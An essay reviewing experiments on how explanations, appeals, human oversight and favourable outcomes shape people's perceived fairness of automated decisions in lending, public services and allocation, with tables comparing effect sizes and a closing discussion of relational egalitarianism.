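Lawmakers who require explanations and appeals often hope these will make automated decisions seem fairer. Researchers have tested this mostly by describing a decision to hundreds of people, changing part of the procedure for some of them, and asking everyone how fair it seems. The answers measure perceived fairness, which may differ from how fairly a system treats people.

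### Explanations and appeals for Kim

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had refused within hours. Some participants learned how much each fact about Kim had counted and what would have changed the result, while others saw only what information the bank had asked for. The software either worked alone or passed cases to an employee when its confidence was low. Depending on the version, Kim had no appeal, could submit objections and new information and have the same process repeated, or could ask a different person for a fresh decision on the original information. The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

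Participants rated the procedure and the information Kim received on a scale from −3 to 3. Explanations accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings of the information, after allowing for the other factors, and the chance to appeal accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings of the procedure. The purpose of the loan made no difference to either effect. The result for explanations repeats an earlier finding by Schoeffer and colleagues. The result for appeals is less certain, because Vaccaro and colleagues had found that none of the appeal designs they tested made people rate a system as fairer.

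The 14% may also overstate what an appeal achieves. Of the seven questions about the procedure, the one whose answers changed most was whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and the description had already told participants that. But ratings of Kim's voice also rose, from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 when Kim could send new information and −0.65 when a different person would decide. Even with an appeal, participants tended to deny that Kim had a say, possibly because neither kind of appeal let Kim put new facts to a new reviewer.

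Yurrita and colleagues found no effect of human oversight on participants' ratings of the procedure. Their data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. Yet in free comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement.

### How much the human does

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) varied the human's role in three public decisions: where to send police patrols, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees so that they find work. Each of the 1,598 participants, all American online workers, read about only one way of making the decisions and rated its fairness from 1 to 7 without learning the results.

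| Who assesses the cases | Policing | School admissions | Refugees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human and software, every time | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Software, with a human sometimes checking | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Software alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People preferred the combination of human and software partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. They thought software alone was less fair than a human alone but about as accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain why they disliked it. The exception was policing, where they rated human officers no fairer than software. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers.

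The employee at Kim's bank, who saw only the uncertain cases, is most like the human who sometimes checks. That arrangement scored 0.20 points higher than software alone. A study would need about 1,900 people to reliably detect a difference that small, so the two studies' results may be consistent.

The official in the third row usually follows the software without examining the case, yet receives an average score close to that of an official who does all the work. This is a problem for anyone who uses ratings to judge human review, because an agency could win much of the approval given to human decisions by employing reviewers who rarely examine cases.

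Other studies have found that people prefer software in some settings. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite one in which students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly than a committee. In another, Black participants preferred traffic cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black officers. People seem to judge software against the particular humans it would replace.

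### Reasons in a refusal letter

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, repeated the comparison between humans and software with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read official letters about a nursery place, a place on a master's course and an asylum seeker's request to move near his sister. Each letter carried either an official's signature or a statement that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons, participants rated the automated decisions 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale.

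The table shows how much different reasons raised the ratings.

| What the letter added | Signed by an official | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria and why this application failed | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Giving people reasons specific to their own case raised ratings the most, and it raised them more for automated decisions than for human ones, narrowing the gap to about 0.2 points. This is good evidence that some of the dislike of automated decisions comes from the lack of an explanation.

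Henning and Langenbach's experiment is weaker evidence about procedure in particular, because they averaged participants' ratings of the decision with their ratings of how the authority had treated the applicant. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.88, so participants who rated the decision as fairer also tended to rate the treatment as fairer.

### Dividing real food

In 2019, Lee and colleagues tested outcome control, which they define broadly to include the power to appeal. They brought 71 people to a laboratory in 23 groups and offered each group food to take home, such as chocolate and crisps. Participants divided points among the items to show what they wanted, and a program called Spliddit allocated the food. The participants then rated the result when they first saw it, again after an explanation, and again after a chance to change it.

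The explanation described Spliddit's rules and showed everyone's points. Some people had felt sorry for someone who got an unpopular item, and were reassured to see that he had wanted it. Others saw that their own share was worth far more points than their neighbour's and thought less of the result.

People saw the allocation as fairer once they had the chance to change it, although only five of the 23 groups changed anything. Some participants tried to improve it and found that they couldn't. Others learned why someone wanted an item. One woman, for example, needed a snack for her flight. Because every group went through the stages in the same order and discussed the food before the last rating, the experiment can't separate the effect of control from the effect of talking.

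### The fair process effect and the pull of a good result

People accept a bad outcome more readily when they think the process was fair, a finding psychologists call the "fair process effect". This effect would explain why some litigants accept awards they dislike. A rival finding is that people call a process fair when it favours them.

Both a hearing and the outcome can affect how people rate a decision-maker. Suppose rejected applicants rate a bank 3 out of 7 without a hearing and 4 with one, while successful applicants rate it 5 either way. The hearing raises rejected applicants' rating by one point, but success still raises the rating by two points without a hearing and by one point with it. The size of each effect therefore matters.

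Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared influences on how fair people think an algorithm's decisions are. In early 2019, they told 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that the site was testing an algorithm to award "Masters" status, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The workers read how the organisation had developed the algorithm and how often it made mistakes about different groups. Each worker then learned whether they had passed, which the researchers had decided at random.

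Failing the test lowered workers' ratings of its fairness by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, while large differences in error rates between groups lowered them by 0.40. On these estimates, a worker who passed a biased test would rate it about 0.6 points higher than a worker who failed an unbiased one. Development procedures, such as who built the algorithm, whether the organisation published details about it and whether staff considered each case, together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

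Failing lowered ratings even among workers who had expected to fail. Workers who thought they deserved to pass might reasonably have taken failing as a sign that the test was bad, but that can't be the whole explanation.

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, found a similar pattern. They asked 929 people in Germany to imagine an AI system allocating work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. When participants got their preferred option, they rated the result 1.44 points higher on a five-point scale and the procedure 0.83 points higher. They also rated the system slightly higher for tasks they considered more mechanical.

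Before each result, participants saw no explanation, a short summary of what the system considered, or a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The type of explanation made no difference overall. Esch and colleagues also found strong evidence that explanations mattered no more to people who didn't get what they wanted than to those who did, contrary to their own expectation and to what some research on the fair process effect suggests.

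However, both studies tested procedure only in limited ways. Wang and colleagues varied how the algorithm was made, and Esch and colleagues varied how much they told participants about how it worked. Participants in both studies could neither appeal nor learn why their own request had failed. The 0.83 points may also overstate people's bias towards a good result, because the standard questionnaire on procedural fairness includes a question about influence over the outcome, and someone who asks for a garden plot and gets it has some reason to think she had influence.

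### Comparing the effects

The studies used different rating scales, so the table gives each effect as a share of the full range of its scale.

| Study | Change | What people rated | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esch and colleagues | Getting the preferred option | The result | 36% |
| Esch and colleagues | Getting the preferred option | The procedure | 21% |
| Henning and Langenbach | Saying why this application failed, in an automated letter | Overall fairness | 20% |
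| Yurrita and colleagues | Adding an appeal to a different person | Voice | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | Passing instead of failing | Overall fairness | 17% |
| Henning and Langenbach | An official instead of automation, without reasons | Overall fairness | 10% |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Adding a human who assesses every case | The procedure | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Similar error rates for all groups | Overall fairness | 7% |

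Giving people a personal reason or an appeal can apparently affect their ratings about as much as a good result does, which suggests that they care about more than winning. But the comparison is rough because the participants and questions differed, and an appeal is bound to raise ratings on a question about voice.

The studies also can't show how much an appeal would console someone who had lost, compared with winning, because the bank refused Kim in every version of the story and the studies in which some people won included no appeals. A better experiment would randomly assign both the decision and a real chance to appeal it.

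### Imagined decisions

Most of these participants had nothing at stake. They judged a decision about Kim or about a stranger's nursery place, and Esch and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew the system's decisions wouldn't affect them. Researchers sometimes choose a fictional applicant on purpose, so that a personal win or loss doesn't outweigh every other influence on participants' judgments. But this makes the participant a bystander, whereas the group-value model concerns what people infer from a procedure about their own place in a group.

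Hermstrüwer and Langenbach defend their use of imagined scenarios by citing research in which people's answers matched their real behaviour very closely. But that research supports scenarios that encourage people to compare options. Each participant in their study saw only one procedure, so the research gives their method limited support.

The studies with something at stake give some reassurance. The Mechanical Turk workers believed their status was at risk until the researchers told them the truth, and Lee and colleagues gave people real food and control over it. But a snack matters much less than a benefit or a mortgage. Someone about to lose her home might care more about both the result and whether anyone listens.

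### Sentences that say nothing

The statement in the German letters that a decision followed "the applicable regulations" gives an applicant no information, since every lawful decision follows them. Henning and Langenbach included it as a placebo, and it raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, a small gain but one an institution can get by adding a sentence. In the university letters signed by an official, it raised ratings about as much as the real reasons did. These results give some experimental support to MacCoun's worry that an institution could offer a pleasant hearing instead of a decent result.

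True explanations can also discourage people from raising a fair complaint. Twelve participants in the food study blamed a bad result on the people who had assigned the points, not on the algorithm. Some participants who were unhappy with their share found it hard to say so because their score looked respectable. In one group, a participant wanted to give their only item to someone who valued it more, and that person agreed. The group dropped the idea after someone else pointed out that it would greatly lower the giver's score.

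This problem is more pressing now that an agency can use a language model to write a fluent, personal reason for every refusal at little cost. The German results suggest that such reasons could raise the perceived fairness of automated decisions by more than a point. Participants had no way to check the reasons they read, so a plausible false reason might have worked as well as a true one. None of these experiments used a language model to decide a case or listen to an applicant, so they can't show how people would judge one. A useful test would give some refused applicants true reasons and others false ones. If both groups gave the same fairness ratings, an agency couldn't use those ratings to show that its explanations were honest.

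In the Mechanical Turk experiment, unequal error rates lowered ratings more when the organisation published details of its algorithm. People therefore don't always give an organisation credit for openness, and their perceptions can respond to real faults if they learn about them.

### Getting used to unfair treatment

People judge a procedure partly by what they expect. A claimant who has never received a reason from a welfare office may be grateful for a form letter, while someone used to a private bank would complain about it. If the first claimant rated the letter highly, her rating would reflect her past treatment more than the letter's quality.

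Groups with reason to distrust a system don't necessarily rate it lower. In the study of policing, schools and refugees, Black participants rated the procedures as fairer than others did, largely because they thought the procedures were more accurate. The sample came from an online marketplace and may not be typical. Even ratings from a typical sample couldn't show that predictive policing treats Black neighbourhoods fairly.

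*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,193 people judged software that helped with hiring or bail decisions. Judgments could depend greatly on who was answering, but participants of all political views and races approved of software that ignored group membership and condemned software that favoured historically privileged groups.

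Participants disagreed about software that favoured historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the neutral software, while conservatives rated it as badly as the discriminatory software. For bail, the split was between racial minorities and the majority. Some participants first read that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust, but this didn't change their views of the software. Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. An average rating would depend on how many people from each group the researchers had recruited, so it can't settle whether courts should lower Black defendants' risk scores, as Zhang proposes.

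### When feeling excluded is part of the wrong

A relational egalitarian can reply that perceptions matter even though they are unreliable evidence about fairness. Claimants who feel from an agency's letters that they don't count may stop asking questions or claiming what they are owed. Feeling like an inferior is also bad in itself, and is part of what Anderson and Young object to. An agency can cause this harm even if it pays every claimant correctly.

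This is a good reason to take reports of exclusion seriously, and low ratings can reveal a wrong that an audit of outcomes would miss. But high ratings can't rule out a wrong. The woman whose carers talk to her as if she were a child is wronged even if she doesn't notice, and a claimant may feel respected by an agency that discards her objections.

People can also be mistaken in feeling excluded. Some who object to software that favours marginalised groups may feel that it treats them as second-class, while others will think the objectors are only losing an unfair advantage. The relational view doesn't require an agency to agree with everyone who feels wronged. But if people have standing, the agency has to answer them, sometimes by telling them that their complaint is mistaken.

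The participants who doubted that Kim had a voice had not been refused a loan themselves, so researchers need to ask people about decisions in their own cases to find out who feels excluded.
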